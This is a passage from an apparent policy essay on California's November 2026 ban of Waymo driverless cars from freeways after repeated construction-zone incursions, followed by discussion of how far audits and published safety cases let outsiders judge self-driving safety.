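On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesperson who called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working.

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway trips in May after cars drove into closed work zones, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the trips were resuming in late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the incident at the traffic break happened the next day.

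Waymo told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and its cars had not hit anything. Potter reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with the earlier recall or with three cars making the same mistake at one site. When a human driver misreads a closure, the error is usually limited to that driver, but cars running the same software can all repeat it.

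Waymo's low crash rate does not resolve the DMV's concern, because crash statistics omit cars that enter a work zone without hitting anyone, and the IIHS study excluded freeways. The restriction could still make passengers less safe if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, since some passengers will now travel with human drivers instead. The DMV had to weigh that possible harm against a known danger to road workers.

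The DMV's response was also narrower than its suspension of Cruise, because Waymo can continue to drive on surface streets. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company also paused freeway service in its other markets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not announced a timetable.

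### Inspection compared with an open invitation

Auditors and regulators can examine software records, question employees and demand sensor recordings, which critics cannot do under Mobileye's invitation. But only a few people take part in an inspection, and they may all rely on material that the developer selected, whereas anyone can check the published RSS formulas without seeing a Mobileye car.

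The announcements from Waymo, Gatik and Mobileye do not name any faults that auditors found. The auditors may have found many faults that the companies then corrected, but an outsider cannot distinguish such an audit from one that found nothing. Developers have some good reasons for secrecy, including protecting trade secrets and preventing hackers from exploiting a weakness. They could still publish a list of defeaters and replies with the sensitive details removed.

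The two most serious faults described here, in Cruise's response to a collision and in Waymo's freeway driving, became public only after they had occurred on the road. Outside evidence helped expose both, from another agency in Cruise's case and from a driver's video in Waymo's. California now requires a safety case before deployment, but the DMV did not mention any duty to publish it when announcing the new rules.
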